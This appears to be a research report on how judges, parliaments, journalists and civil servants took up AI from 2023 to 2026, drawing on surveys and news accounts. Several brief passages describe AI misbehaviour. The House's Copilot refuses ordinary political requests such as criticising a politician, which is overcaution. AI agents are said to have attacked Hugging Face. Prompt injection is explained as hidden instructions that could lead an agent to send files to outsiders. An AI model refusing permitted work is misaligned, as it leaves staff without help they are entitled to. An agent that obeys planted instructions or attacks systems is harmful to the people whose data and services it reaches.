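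In the summer of 2025, AI errors appeared in rulings by two federal judges within a month. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against a drug company, CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote that the opinion contained made-up quotations from the defendants and from the cases it cited, and gave the wrong outcomes for some of those cases. Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed these errors in a letter to the judge. Neals (2025) replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against chambers and law school rules, and that an unchecked draft had been issued by mistake. He withdrew the opinion. His corrected version in late August reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

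The other case involved a check on government. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a suit by a teachers' union and others against the state's attorney general. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and Wingate replaced it on 23 July after the defendants pointed out errors. Wingate (2025) also blamed the errors on an early draft that had skipped the usual review.

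The parties caught both mistakes, one in about three weeks and the other in three days, but the mistakes made chambers more cautious. Neals put his verbal ban in writing, to stay in force until national policy arrives. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites. In the survey that December, one judge wrote that recent errors of this kind were a reason not to explore AI further, and another wrote that they would have to consider resigning if they published an invented citation. The number of judges put off by the episodes is unknown, but one bad citation harms a judge personally much more than saving an afternoon helps.

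### Tools that trail the frontier

The products judges trust most may be among the weaker ones. Ho and Martin report that when researchers asked for all the federal crimes in the US Code, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026, they asked Westlaw's tool and Claude Fable 5, then a recent frontier model, to compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. Claude made mistakes, but its answer was substantially better for at least seven of the states. These are only a few tests, reported by two advocates of giving judges frontier models, and the products change quickly. Still, Ho and Martin have a plausible explanation, which is that agents able to plan and carry out a long search have historically reached general-purpose products before legal ones.

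Official advice can also lag behind the models, so a judge who follows it to the letter may be relying on an assessment of older ones. The English guidance of April 2025 still referred to Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini 14 months earlier, and it told judges that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". By August 2026, Ho and Martin could cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in about 75% of comparisons.

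## How quickly have legislatures taken up AI?

By 2026, nearly nine in ten parliaments used AI for something, but very few had built it into their regular procedures. In the US House of Representatives, staff could experiment with ChatGPT within seven months of its launch. Senate staff waited more than three years for permission to use any chatbot with official data.

### What counts as using AI

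The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, regularly surveys their use of technology. For its *World e-Parliament Report 2024*, 115 parliaments and chambers responded between October 2023 and January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT came out. Of these, 29% were using AI "in some form or other", compared with 10% in 2020, when nearly all the use was experimental.

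The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) puts the share at 88%, based on preliminary data for 2026. The full report had not been published as of 1 July, and the IPU did not say how many parliaments the new figure is based on or how the question was worded.

The 2024 definition was broad. The IPU mentioned transcription, translation and cybersecurity as uses, so a parliament could count as a user if it had one program that transcribed debates. Spain's Senate has automated its transcription since 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The IPU also noted that AI was starting to appear in software that parliaments already had, so a parliament could begin using AI without deciding to. In the same report, the IPU describes the 29% as parliaments where AI was "becoming more widely adopted", which isn't quite the same as parliaments that use AI.

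A rise from 29% to 88% is too large to come only from a change in who answered, so AI has almost certainly spread to many more parliaments. But the figures don't show how much each parliament uses it. The IPU's maturity scale is a better guide to that. It runs from level 0, where a few individuals use AI informally without any controls, to level 5. Pilot projects are typical of level 2, and embedded use begins at level 4. In a poll of more than 180 people at an online event in February, described in the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), about a third put their parliament at each of levels 0, 1 and 2.

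The poll is rough because several people may have answered for the same parliament, and an introductory event probably attracts beginners. But the IPU's own view is only slightly more favourable. It thinks even the most advanced parliaments are typically between levels 2 and 3.

### Undeclared use and a model that disappeared

In May 2026, senior officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome for three days to discuss what had and hadn't worked with AI. They said much of the AI use in their parliaments was informal and undeclared, with members and staff relying on their own tools. Several parliaments had found it more effective to offer a supported tool than to forbid unsupported ones. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) concludes that unsanctioned use is mainly a sign that official tools don't meet people's needs.

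Undeclared use makes adoption lag harder to measure, because a parliament's administration can only report the use it knows about. It also creates problems that the administration may discover late. Some members had bought AI tools themselves, which left their parliaments with purchasing responsibilities they hadn't expected. A parliament can also become legally responsible for data it doesn't control in practice.

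According to the IPU's account of the meeting, the main obstacle for most parliaments is capacity, not funding. Very few have created jobs devoted to AI, and most add the work to existing posts. In the 2024 survey, by contrast, more parliaments named insufficient funding (59%) than a lack of experienced staff (48%) as a barrier to digital projects in general. The order may have changed since then, or the parliaments that sent officials to Rome may be richer than average. The two barriers are also hard to separate, because experienced staff cost money.

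A commercial AI model used by one parliament, which the IPU does not name, was switched off with little warning. The institution then has to find a replacement, test it and perhaps repeat the security authorisation, which can set back adoption. Running a model from downloaded weights would have avoided this. Spain's Senate chose to run AI on its own hardware, though mainly for security. The IPU considers complete independence from suppliers neither realistic nor desirable. It recommends using commercial models where they make sense, applying stricter rules to sensitive data, and being able to move work from one supplier to another.

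### Parliaments in the European Union

A survey of EU parliaments gives more detail about what they do with AI. COSAC, a conference of the parliamentary committees that handle EU affairs, set a deadline of 9 February 2026 and received 36 responses from national parliaments, individual chambers and the European Parliament. Seventeen used commercial or externally developed AI tools, and 12 had built at least one tool themselves, COSAC (2026) reported. The most common purposes were clerical:

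| Purpose of AI tools | Parliaments or chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research or finding information | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing letters from citizens | 0 |

Eleven also mentioned transcription when COSAC asked for further details. Research may include some scrutiny of governments, but only five respondents used AI to analyse proposed laws, which is closer to a parliament's role as a check. Others use it for legislative paperwork. Both French chambers, for instance, use AI to sort and classify amendments, and Italy's Senate has a program that recognises references to other laws. The Italian Senate also worries about AI being used for procedural obstruction, presumably by members who generate amendments in bulk, which a parliament might then need AI to process.

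Accuracy was the most commonly cited obstacle, chosen by 26 of the 33 respondents that answered the question. Another 22 responses cited data protection and other legal or ethical concerns. Sixteen respondents chose budgets and only seven chose a lack of technical expertise, so the EU's parliaments appear to see money as a bigger problem than the officials in Rome did. Six cited institutional inertia or resistance to change.

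Germany's Bundestag said that its administrative procedures don't suit general-purpose AI. For example, a form that asks what a system is for would be hard to fill in for a chatbot, which can draft a letter, translate a treaty or write a computer program. The Bundestag also listed the speed of AI progress as a challenge.

Twenty-five respondents had trained their staff in AI, but only seven of those had also trained members. Another six respondents had trained nobody. The administration of Poland's lower house adopted binding rules on staff use of AI on 14 November 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. In February 2026, Spain's parliament was still waiting for final approval of its guidelines, and Hungary's was still writing its own.

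### The US Congress, step by step

The dates are clearer for the US Congress. On 23 June 2023, the House's Chief Administrative Officer told staff that they could use ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, but no other chatbot. The notice, *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (Szpindor, 2023), restricted the tool to "research and evaluation". Staff could not paste in text that wasn't already public, and offices could not make the chatbot part of their regular workflow. The House had permitted experiments seven months after ChatGPT's release, but not the routine use that would end its adoption lag.

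Even this limited permission required legal and cybersecurity reviews. Clocker (2024) told the committee in charge that the House's administrators had examined ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and had obtained changes to ChatGPT's terms and conditions before the committee approved it. A smaller parliament might have had to accept the standard terms or go without ChatGPT.

In December 2023, the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) listed the House's uses of AI, including first drafts of talking points, summaries of long documents, help with drafting bills, and letters to constituents. The House still limited ChatGPT Plus to "research and evaluation", though officials were discussing whether to lift the limit. Some of the work was done with other software, but the list suggests that routine use had begun before the House fully allowed it.

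In February 2024, the House's administrators stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus, leaving offices to buy it themselves, but they also stopped requiring offices to report their use, which they hoped would encourage more of it. In March, they announced that they would remove the commercial version of Microsoft's Copilot from House computers, while continuing to allow ChatGPT Plus. A government version of Copilot was due within months, but offices had to wait until January 2026 to sign up for the licences that the House eventually bought.

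The House also took a year to agree on a general policy. The committee requested one in August 2023 and received a draft in March 2024. It approved the policy in late August 2024, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). Staff could then generally use AI for internal work that involved no sensitive information or major decisions. They needed a manager's approval for anything more sophisticated, such as letters to constituents or a member's talking points, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

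| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | House allows experiments with ChatGPT Plus | 7 |
| March 2024 | House announces removal of commercial Copilot | 15 |
| August 2024 | House approves a general AI policy | 21 |
| Summer 2025 | House buys 6,000 Copilot licences | 30–33 |
| October 2025 | Senate creates a separate approval tier for official data | 34 |
| January 2026 | House offices can sign up for Copilot | 37 |
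| March 2026 | Senate approves three chatbots for official data | 39 |

The 39 months overstate the Senate's delay. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate allowed ChatGPT, Bard and Bing's chatbot in 2023, though only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. FedScoop found some Senate offices experimenting with AI in 2024, but use was not widespread. In October 2025, the Senate divided its approvals into two tiers, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data. Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were the first tools approved for official data, about five months later.

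Senate aides could already ask a chatbot to explain a published bill, and the March 2026 approval let them use one on unpublished drafts too. The Senate's memo, published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, says that Copilot can help with drafting, briefing material and research, and that every Senate employee will get one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

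Judges in England and Wales had a secure chatbot on their devices 11 months before the US Senate approved one. But Congress wrote rules sooner than the US federal courts did. The House had its general AI policy 11 months before those courts sent out interim guidance.

### Slow reviews and fast staff

In March 2026, Aubrey Wilson told a House appropriations subcommittee in written testimony that Congress was falling further behind. Wilson, a former House staffer, works at the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson wrote that security approval for a new tool often took more than a year and that some requests never received a formal reply. Every submission went through the same review, whether it was a minor update to an approved tool or a new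 product that would handle constituents' data.

A review that long can create a large version lag. On Mozilla's estimate that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, the newest model after a 12-month review could handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(12 / 5.5) ≈ 4.5

The calculation applies only when the House approves a particular version of a model. If it approves a service whose supplier keeps updating the model, staff may get the newer model automatically, although they still wait a year for the service itself.

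Wilson also found that staff at every training session felt behind and were unsure what the rules allowed. Training organised by the House and delivered by Microsoft had started only in February 2026. The House had planned an AI "center of excellence" since April 2024, but the center still had no staff or funding of its own. Wilson asked for $1 million for an office to support and train House offices, and $500,000 to speed up security reviews and sort tools by risk. POPVOX has an interest in the subject because it provides training, but it sells no software and has philanthropic funding.

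The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house think tank, has tested AI on bill summaries for years, but thousands of bills still lack one. In March, the acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, requested an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for the service. Without one, "we will be left behind, as will Congress", he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). But he also told the subcommittee that the service could not accept a single hallucination (an invented fact) or bad citation. Wilson objects that no AI system can meet this standard today, so an expensive platform would sit unused. The service's caution is understandable, since members of both parties rely on its work, but a person could check draft summaries before publication, as judges' clerks are supposed to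 check citations.

Five months later, reporters found that Congress was adopting AI quickly and broadly, with little oversight. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. It opens by describing how the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a proposed defence amendment with part of a chatbot's reply, including the timestamp, still attached. Luna was unconcerned and said that most staff use AI.

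Some uses were close to the core of legislative work. One Republican aide used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and that aide's subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Others were more mundane, such as finding contact details for local reporters. Most staff said they didn't know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone for breaking them.

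Wilson's testimony and the Post's findings are compatible, because the slow reviews delay tools that the House has not yet approved, while the Post mostly describes people using chatbots that have already passed review. A general chatbot can do many jobs, so a few approvals can cover many uses. *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) reports, from an interview with Wilson, that by mid-2026 the House allowed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and the Senate allowed all of these except Claude.

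Use also varies greatly between offices because each member, like each judge, decides how much AI to allow. Wilson told Tews that some members had banned AI and many staffers had never written a prompt, while other offices had fully adopted AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final speeches, and her office does unannounced checks. A former House staffer described his office as a "free-for-all".

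Neither account gives the share of staff who use AI every week, so neither can be compared with the 22.4% found among federal judges. People who agree to discuss AI with a reporter are probably keener than average, and offices that ask for training may be less experienced. The closest available figure is for the House, where about half of the 6,000 Copilot licences were in use by August 2026. That figure doesn't show how often people used Copilot, and it leaves out those who preferred ChatGPT or Claude.

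Some staff may have had good reason to prefer other tools. The Washington Post reports that the House's Copilot refuses political requests, including requests to criticise a politician or party. That is a serious limitation in a legislature, where much of the work is criticising politicians. An aide who wanted help with a speech attacking a minister's record would have to use another chatbot or write it unaided.

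Legislatures can adopt AI very quickly when fewer people have to approve its use. Many US state legislatures have no rules on AI. In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses it for almost everything, including policy research, emails, speeches and legislation. She doesn't need permission, and she has nobody else to do the work. But a legislature that adopts AI this way has no agreed method of checking the results.

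### Chatbots without agents

In September 2026, Senate offices had chatbots but could not use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the public debate about AI safety, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, an article by McDaniel (2026) for the broadcaster NPR. The unavailable tools would have included AI agents, like the ones that had attacked Hugging Face in July.

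This version lag concerns the type of tool, not the age of the model. A Senate aide might have a very recent model in ChatGPT and still be unable to do what an agent's user can. According to the Senate's March memo, Copilot had access only to what a user put into a prompt and could not search shared folders, internal drives or email by itself. Suppose an aide has 3,000 documents from a government department and wants to know when its officials first learned of a safety problem. With such a chatbot, the aide has to choose which documents to share and keep track of the answers. An agent with access to the folder could open the documents itself, follow a name from one to the next and draw up a timeline for the aide to check.

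The same access makes agents riskier. Officials at the Rome meeting discussed prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page, hoping an AI system will obey them. A chatbot that obeys them may give a bad answer, but an agent could also send files to an outsider. The officials considered agents harder to govern than chatbots, and their most repeated point was that parliaments should redesign their procedures before introducing agents. The Senate's caution is therefore defensible, although it gives staff less chance to learn how agents behave.

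A ban doesn't necessarily stop people from experimenting either. In the House, one Republican aide had exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account. He told Claude to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, which updated itself after each new conversation. Claude also ran his office's communications budget. This is close to what an agent does. The aide told The Washington Post that he wasn't sure exactly what the rules permitted.

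Legislatures usually change their technology gradually, though the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) considers the pandemic, when many moved their sittings online, a notable exception. The people overseeing AI companies may therefore have to judge tools they have never been allowed to try. A Senate subcommittee held its hearing on the July attack about a week after NPR's report.

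## How quickly have journalists taken up AI?

Journalists took up AI sooner than judges did. In the autumn of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, more than half of UK journalists used some form of AI every week. Their newsrooms were much slower to make it part of normal procedure. Journalists mostly used it for chores such as transcription. Few used it for work closer to the press's role as a check on power, such as analysing documents or verifying claims.

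### A survey of UK journalists

The best evidence comes from *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025), published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford. It analyses responses from 1,004 journalists, collected between 29 August and 4 November 2024. The report came out a year later, so its figures are a baseline rather than a description of newsrooms now.

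The survey asked about AI use twice. It began with a general question about how often journalists worked with AI, then listed 31 tasks and asked how often they used AI for each. The second question found many more users among the same people:

| Use of AI in journalistic work | General question | List of 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 11% | 27% |
| 1–4 times a week | 23% | 29% |
| 1–3 times a month | 16% | 16% |
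| Less than once a month | 15% | 11% |
| Never | 36% | 16% |

Weekly use was therefore either 34% or 56%. Thurman and colleagues think the list reminded people of uses they had forgotten, and they treat the higher figure as their main result. That figure is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on a broad definition of AI that includes rule-based automation, some of which is much older than ChatGPT. Under this definition, a reporter whose only AI tool is a grammar checker could count as a daily user.

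Even the lower figure is well above the 22.4% of US federal judges who reported weekly use in December 2025, more than a year later. The comparison is rough because the judges work in a different country and were asked questions on twelve named products, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The researchers emailed 18,263 journalists up to ten times each and estimated the response rate at only 5.5%, or somewhat higher because many emails never arrived. The sample had a higher share of men than the census, perhaps because men are keener on AI and so more willing to respond. It was also older, and older journalists used AI less. These two biases would skew estimates of AI use in opposite directions, but nobody knows whether they cancel out.

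The adoption rate depends on the measure, because newsrooms were far behind their staff. Among journalists, 84% had used AI at least once and 56% used it weekly. Of the journalists who knew how far their main outlet had integrated AI, 40% said not at all, 45% said to a limited extent, 11% said moderately, and only about 4% reported extensive or full integration.

### What had changed by 2026

Use has spread since then. Cision, which sells software to public relations firms, surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 countries and territories in January and February 2026. About a fifth did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). In Australia, Medianet (2026) found that 54% of journalists used generative AI. The two results differ widely, perhaps because Medianet's figure covers only generative AI, and neither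 measures how often journalists use it. Like Cision, Medianet serves the public relations industry, and the journalists who answer their surveys may not be typical.

In the last quarter of 2025, 93% of respondents to a survey of publishers said their company used AI, up from 42% in 2022, according to Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc*. These figures cover whole companies, so a publisher counts even if its advertising department uses AI and its reporters don't.

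*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April how far AI was part of daily production. The study comes from the consultancy FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers. For transcription and translation, 78% of newsrooms used AI, including 10% where the process was "fully agentic", meaning that AI ran it with little human involvement. For most other work, such as copyediting, verification and planning stories, 21% to 40% used AI, and no more than 4% had a fully agentic process.

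These figures can't be compared directly with the UK survey of 1,004 journalists to measure growth, because most respondents were editors, chief executives and other leaders, recruited by email, LinkedIn and personal invitation. The Reuters Institute's January 2026 survey of 280 news leaders has the same limitation. Leaders know what their organisation has bought and plans to do, but may not know how individual reporters use AI. They may also be keener on AI than their staff. In the UK survey, 18% of journalists with authority over long-term strategy used AI daily, compared with 6% of those with limited editorial responsibility.

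The later survey suggests that the pattern of 2024 still held in 2026. AI was common for transcription and translation but still uncommon in work that requires a journalist's judgement.

### Chores and investigations

The UK survey separates these kinds of work most clearly. The table shows the share of journalists who had ever used AI for each task, and the share who had noticed others at their main outlet using it for that task.

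| Task | Had ever used AI for it | Had seen it at their outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 61% | 34% |
| Translation | 48% | 17% |
| Grammar checking or copyediting | 34% | 16% |
| Story research | 31% | 8% |
| Analysing data or documents | 19% | 5% |
| Fact-checking and verification | 16% | 4% |

Only the last three rows come close to investigative work, and "story research" could equally mean background reading for any kind of story. Thurman and colleagues suggest that accuracy explains the order. Journalists can easily correct a transcript against the recording, but a mistake in a fact-check can end up in print.

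Language tools help investigations. A reporter with 40 hours of recorded interviews can search a transcript in seconds, and one with leaked contracts in a foreign language can identify which are worth sending to a translator. But the tools save just as much time on other reporting, such as an interview with a chef, and these surveys don't distinguish between the two uses.

The Cronkite School of Journalism at Arizona State University catalogued 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Most automated routine production, according to the school's *A Field Report*, but some let reporters process more material than they could have read or listened to themselves, including tools that monitor public meetings, analyse documents or support investigative research. The catalogue covers only projects that newsrooms have made public, so it could miss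 investigative teams that keep their methods private.

Lambertini and colleagues describe tools built by two American newspapers as among the more ambitious uses of AI in newsgathering. The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scribe, which transcribes videos of public meetings so that reporters can follow many local councils and school districts. The New York Times built a tool that monitors and summarises podcasts from the "manosphere", a loose group of online shows aimed at men, to help its reporters understand how political conversations develop there.

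The gain from a tool like Scribe is easy to estimate. Suppose a newspaper covers 40 councils, and each holds a two-hour meeting twice a month:

40 × 2 × 2 = 160 hours

Watching every meeting would take one reporter's entire working month, so reporters would watch very few. With transcripts, a reporter can search all 40 councils' meetings for a contractor's name in an afternoon. The search only produces a lead, and someone still has to listen to the recording, get the contract, and ask the councillor about it. The search also misses anything officials said outside the meeting, where a corrupt deal is more likely to happen.

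The Cronkite School reports that the cost of building such a tool has fallen so far that individual journalists and small teams can develop prototypes quickly, and that technical capacity no longer limits experiments. A prototype may be enough for a single investigation if a reporter checks each result by hand, but a tool that a whole newsroom depends on also needs someone to test it, fix it and decide who may see the information it holds.

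It also needs people who know journalism. Phoebe Connelly, who worked on Ask The Post, the Washington Post's chatbot for readers, told Lambertini and colleagues that some of the technologists building it did not know the inverted pyramid, the convention of putting a news story's most important facts first. She thinks a team needs subject experts partly because they know which questions will reveal why a tool is failing. For an investigation into procurement, that expert might be a reporter who has read enough contracts to recognise a strange one. Training such a reporter takes years, and a better model does little to shorten that time.

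### Starting alone

Commercial newsrooms don't have to follow the public purchasing rules that slow down courts and parliaments, and journalists don't need security authorisation to try a chatbot on a press release. Thurman and colleagues found that freelancers, who have no employer to buy software for them, used AI about as often as permanent staff after accounting for age and gender. This suggests that access to tools is not the main obstacle.

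Some of this use is probably hidden. Story research was the fourth most common use when UK journalists described their own work, but only the eighth when they described what they had seen at their outlet. The researchers suggest this may be because some journalists are uncomfortable telling colleagues that they use AI for research. An editor who doesn't know that a reporter used a chatbot for research can't check for the errors that chatbots typically make.

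Publicly owned media, such as the BBC, behave a little more like public bodies than commercial media do. About 70% of their journalists said their outlet had guidelines on matters such as human oversight and data privacy, compared with roughly 40% in commercial media. They were also more likely to report that their outlet offered AI training (57% against 29%), but less likely to report any AI integration (53% against 64%). The difference in integration may be partly chance, because only 87 of the journalists who answered that question worked for publicly owned outlets, but it would fit organisations that write rules before they adopt AI.

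### Embedding slowly

The leaders surveyed in 2026 most often cited a lack of skills as a barrier to wider AI adoption (61%), followed by cultural resistance (52%) and unclear uses (45%). Fewer cited insufficient budget, which came fourth at 29%, or legal concerns (21%). Only 216 respondents answered this question, and they included many of the executives who set the budgets.

Journalists complain more about resources. *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (RBR, 2026) reports that 49% of respondents to Cision's survey named shrinking budgets, staff cuts and growing workloads among their main professional challenges, up from 29% a year earlier. The two findings are compatible. A chatbot subscription is cheap, but a week of training for 50 reporters takes 50 weeks of staff time, when the newsroom may have just lost five reporters. The shortage can speed up individual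 use, because overworked reporters have more reason to try tools that save time, while leaving nobody free to redesign how the newsroom works.

Training is scarce. In 2024, 32% of UK journalists said their outlet provided AI training. In 2026, 61% of newsrooms had no formal programme for training staff in new skills of any kind.

Bonnier News, a Nordic group with about 2,000 journalists, built its own AI assistant, a shared library of prompts and a tool that lets staff make their own agents, but then had to persuade people to use them. Freja Sofia Kalderén, its development editor, kept meeting colleagues who had tried AI once, seen it make something up and given up. Her workshops now focus more on what AI is and what it is good for than on particular features. She told Lambertini and colleagues that use jumps after each round of training and then settles at a higher level than before.

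Often nobody in the newsroom is responsible for AI. In the same survey, 34% of organisations had nobody in charge of AI, and in another 23% the person in charge was an executive outside editorial. Those newsrooms reported the lowest use and the least knowledge of AI. Among the 22% with an AI specialist in the editorial team, almost half reported that both use and knowledge were widespread. The specialists may have contributed to this, but newsrooms that already favour AI are also more likely to hire them. Several large publishers created such posts only in 2025. Business Insider appointed a newsroom AI lead in May of that year, two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, about as long as judges in England and Wales waited for a secure chatbot.

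Newsrooms also have good reasons to be slow. A news organisation depends on readers believing it, and 57% of UK journalists were extremely concerned about AI's effect on accuracy. Early in 2025, Apple suspended an AI service that had sent users inaccurate news alerts under the BBC's logo, though the BBC had not written them. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a nine-country Reuters Institute survey in which only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

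This is a strong argument against letting AI write the news, but a weak one against using it to search 10,000 invoices before a reporter writes anything. The BBC's guidelines are similarly more open to AI that supplies information or analysis to its journalists than to AI that creates content for publication. Many newsrooms may not have looked for investigative uses. They most often judge whether AI works by the time it saves, a measure cited by 42% of newsrooms, and by that standard a transcription tool will usually beat one that takes three months to find a single fraud.

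### Protecting sources

A reporter who puts leaked documents into a commercial chatbot, even a paid one, could expose the source. The company that runs the chatbot may store what users type, and could then have a data breach or be ordered by a court to hand over the records. A document can reveal who leaked it even if it doesn't name them, for example if only three officials received that version. The source could lose their job or go to prison, so the newsroom has to decide what material it may send outside before it chooses a model.

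In 2024, only 43% of UK journalists who knew their outlet's rules on AI said that these covered data privacy and security. Journalists were also less worried about accidentally exposing personal data than about any of the other six risks in the survey. Most of them write about subjects such as business, food or sport and rarely hold anything a government would want to find, which makes these findings less alarming.

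An investigative team's strongest reason to want an open-weight model may be to protect its sources, since it can run the model on a computer disconnected from the internet. A small newsroom would have to accept a model up to a year behind the most advanced ones. A larger newsroom could rent powerful machines to run a better model, but would have to trust the company that owns the machines.

Most newsrooms depend on suppliers. Among UK journalists who knew where their outlet's AI tools came from, 57% said it used only tools made by other companies, and 9% said it used only its own. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, warns that newsroom AI policies rarely give guidance on purchasing, even though the algorithms inside a tool may subtly influence editorial decisions. For instance, a reporter might never notice that a summary tool consistently leaves out a certain kind of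 criticism. The House of Representatives' Copilot refuses to criticise politicians, which is easier to notice.

A newspaper investigating its own AI supplier has the same problem as a court hearing a case against its own supplier, but the newspaper can switch to a competitor's model without the other side's agreement.

### Small outlets and poorer countries

Small outlets can start using AI easily but struggle to go further. In the UK survey, 57% of journalists at independent outlets reported some AI integration, not far below the 63% at outlets owned by large groups. But only 14% of those at independents could get AI training through their outlet, compared with 50% in the groups, and 76% said their outlet relied entirely on other companies' tools. The Cronkite School likewise found that the projects it catalogued were concentrated in large national outlets, well-funded digital publishers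 and some nonprofits. Scrutiny of local government may therefore improve least, although a paper with three reporters would gain the most from a cheap tool that covers 40 councils.

Outside rich countries, many journalists took up AI early and largely without help. Radcliffe (2025), in *Journalism in the AI era*, surveyed 221 journalists in more than 70 developing and emerging economies for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, between 22 October and 3 November 2024. Of these, 81.7% used AI in their work. Among the users, 49.4% did so daily and another 30.6% weekly, which implies that the share of all respondents using it at least weekly was:

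0.817 × (0.494 + 0.306) ≈ 65%

This is higher than either UK figure from the same months, but it doesn't show that journalists in Kenya or Guatemala use AI more than those in Britain. Everyone surveyed had taken one of the foundation's training courses and chosen to answer questions about AI. Radcliffe accepts that the sample is not representative.

Of those who used AI, 42.9% used it for data analysis and 37.6% for fact-checking, far above the shares in Britain. An editor in Ghana described using it to work through complex data on HIV and the environment. The difference may arise because reporters in small newsrooms have nobody else to ask for this kind of help, but it could also come from the sample or how the question was worded.

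Their employers had given them little guidance. Only 13% of respondents reported an official AI policy at work, while 79% said there was no clear one, though CNTI thinks the share without a policy has almost certainly changed since then. Of those who used AI, 57.6% had taught themselves. About 5% of respondents said their employer had banned or opposed AI. The J·Index database lists thousands of examples of AI adoption in newsrooms across 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* (2026), but this count doesn't show what share of newsrooms use AI.

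Non-users in Radcliffe's survey most often cited a lack of knowledge (55%) or training (53%), and 47% had no access to the tools. The survey had only about 40 non-users, so the ranking of these reasons means little. Language is a further obstacle, which training journalists does not remove. The leading models were trained mostly on English and Western material and may work less well for other languages and regions. A reporter investigating a provincial government whose records are handwritten in a language few websites use could get the newest model on the day of its release and still have to read the files unaided.

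## How quickly have civil services and public auditors taken up AI?

By the end of 2025, most large US federal agencies had each given an AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, and 27% of UK civil servants who answered a survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Public auditors may be slower. The UK's National Audit Office expects AI to become a routine part of its own work only in 2030–35.

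### Two roles in one workforce

Most civil servants mainly carry out the executive's decisions. They pay benefits, collect taxes and run prisons. An official who uses AI to process benefit claims faster helps claimants and makes the government more effective, but does not restrain ministers.

Far fewer people have the job of restraining government. Inspectors general investigate fraud and abuse inside US agencies, ombudsmen investigate complaints from the public, and audit offices, usually acting on behalf of the legislature, examine how departments spend money. Any official can also refuse or report an unlawful order, though few ever need to.

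Most figures on AI in government cover only departments' use of AI in their own work, or combine it with auditors' use of AI to check that work. Suppose a benefits department uses AI to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, and an auditor uses AI to test whether the department chose them lawfully. A survey might count both as government use of AI. If the department's use then grows tenfold and the auditor's stays the same, the survey will show rapid adoption even though the auditor has fallen further behind.

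Some uses belong entirely to the first role. The US Department of Health and Human Services has two tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI replacing officials because an official doing the same work by hand might object to an instruction or leak it.

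### The US federal inventories

A presidential order in December 2020 directed federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later made the lists a legal requirement. Each entry, or "use case", is one purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, such as summarising patients' records. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, analyses three years of these lists. The 2024 total below comes from the news site ExecutiveGov.

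| Year | Use cases | Agencies reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024 | about 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | more than 3,600 | 41 |

The number of agencies nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, which explains some of the growth. The 69% rise in 2025 came from about the same number of agencies as in 2024.

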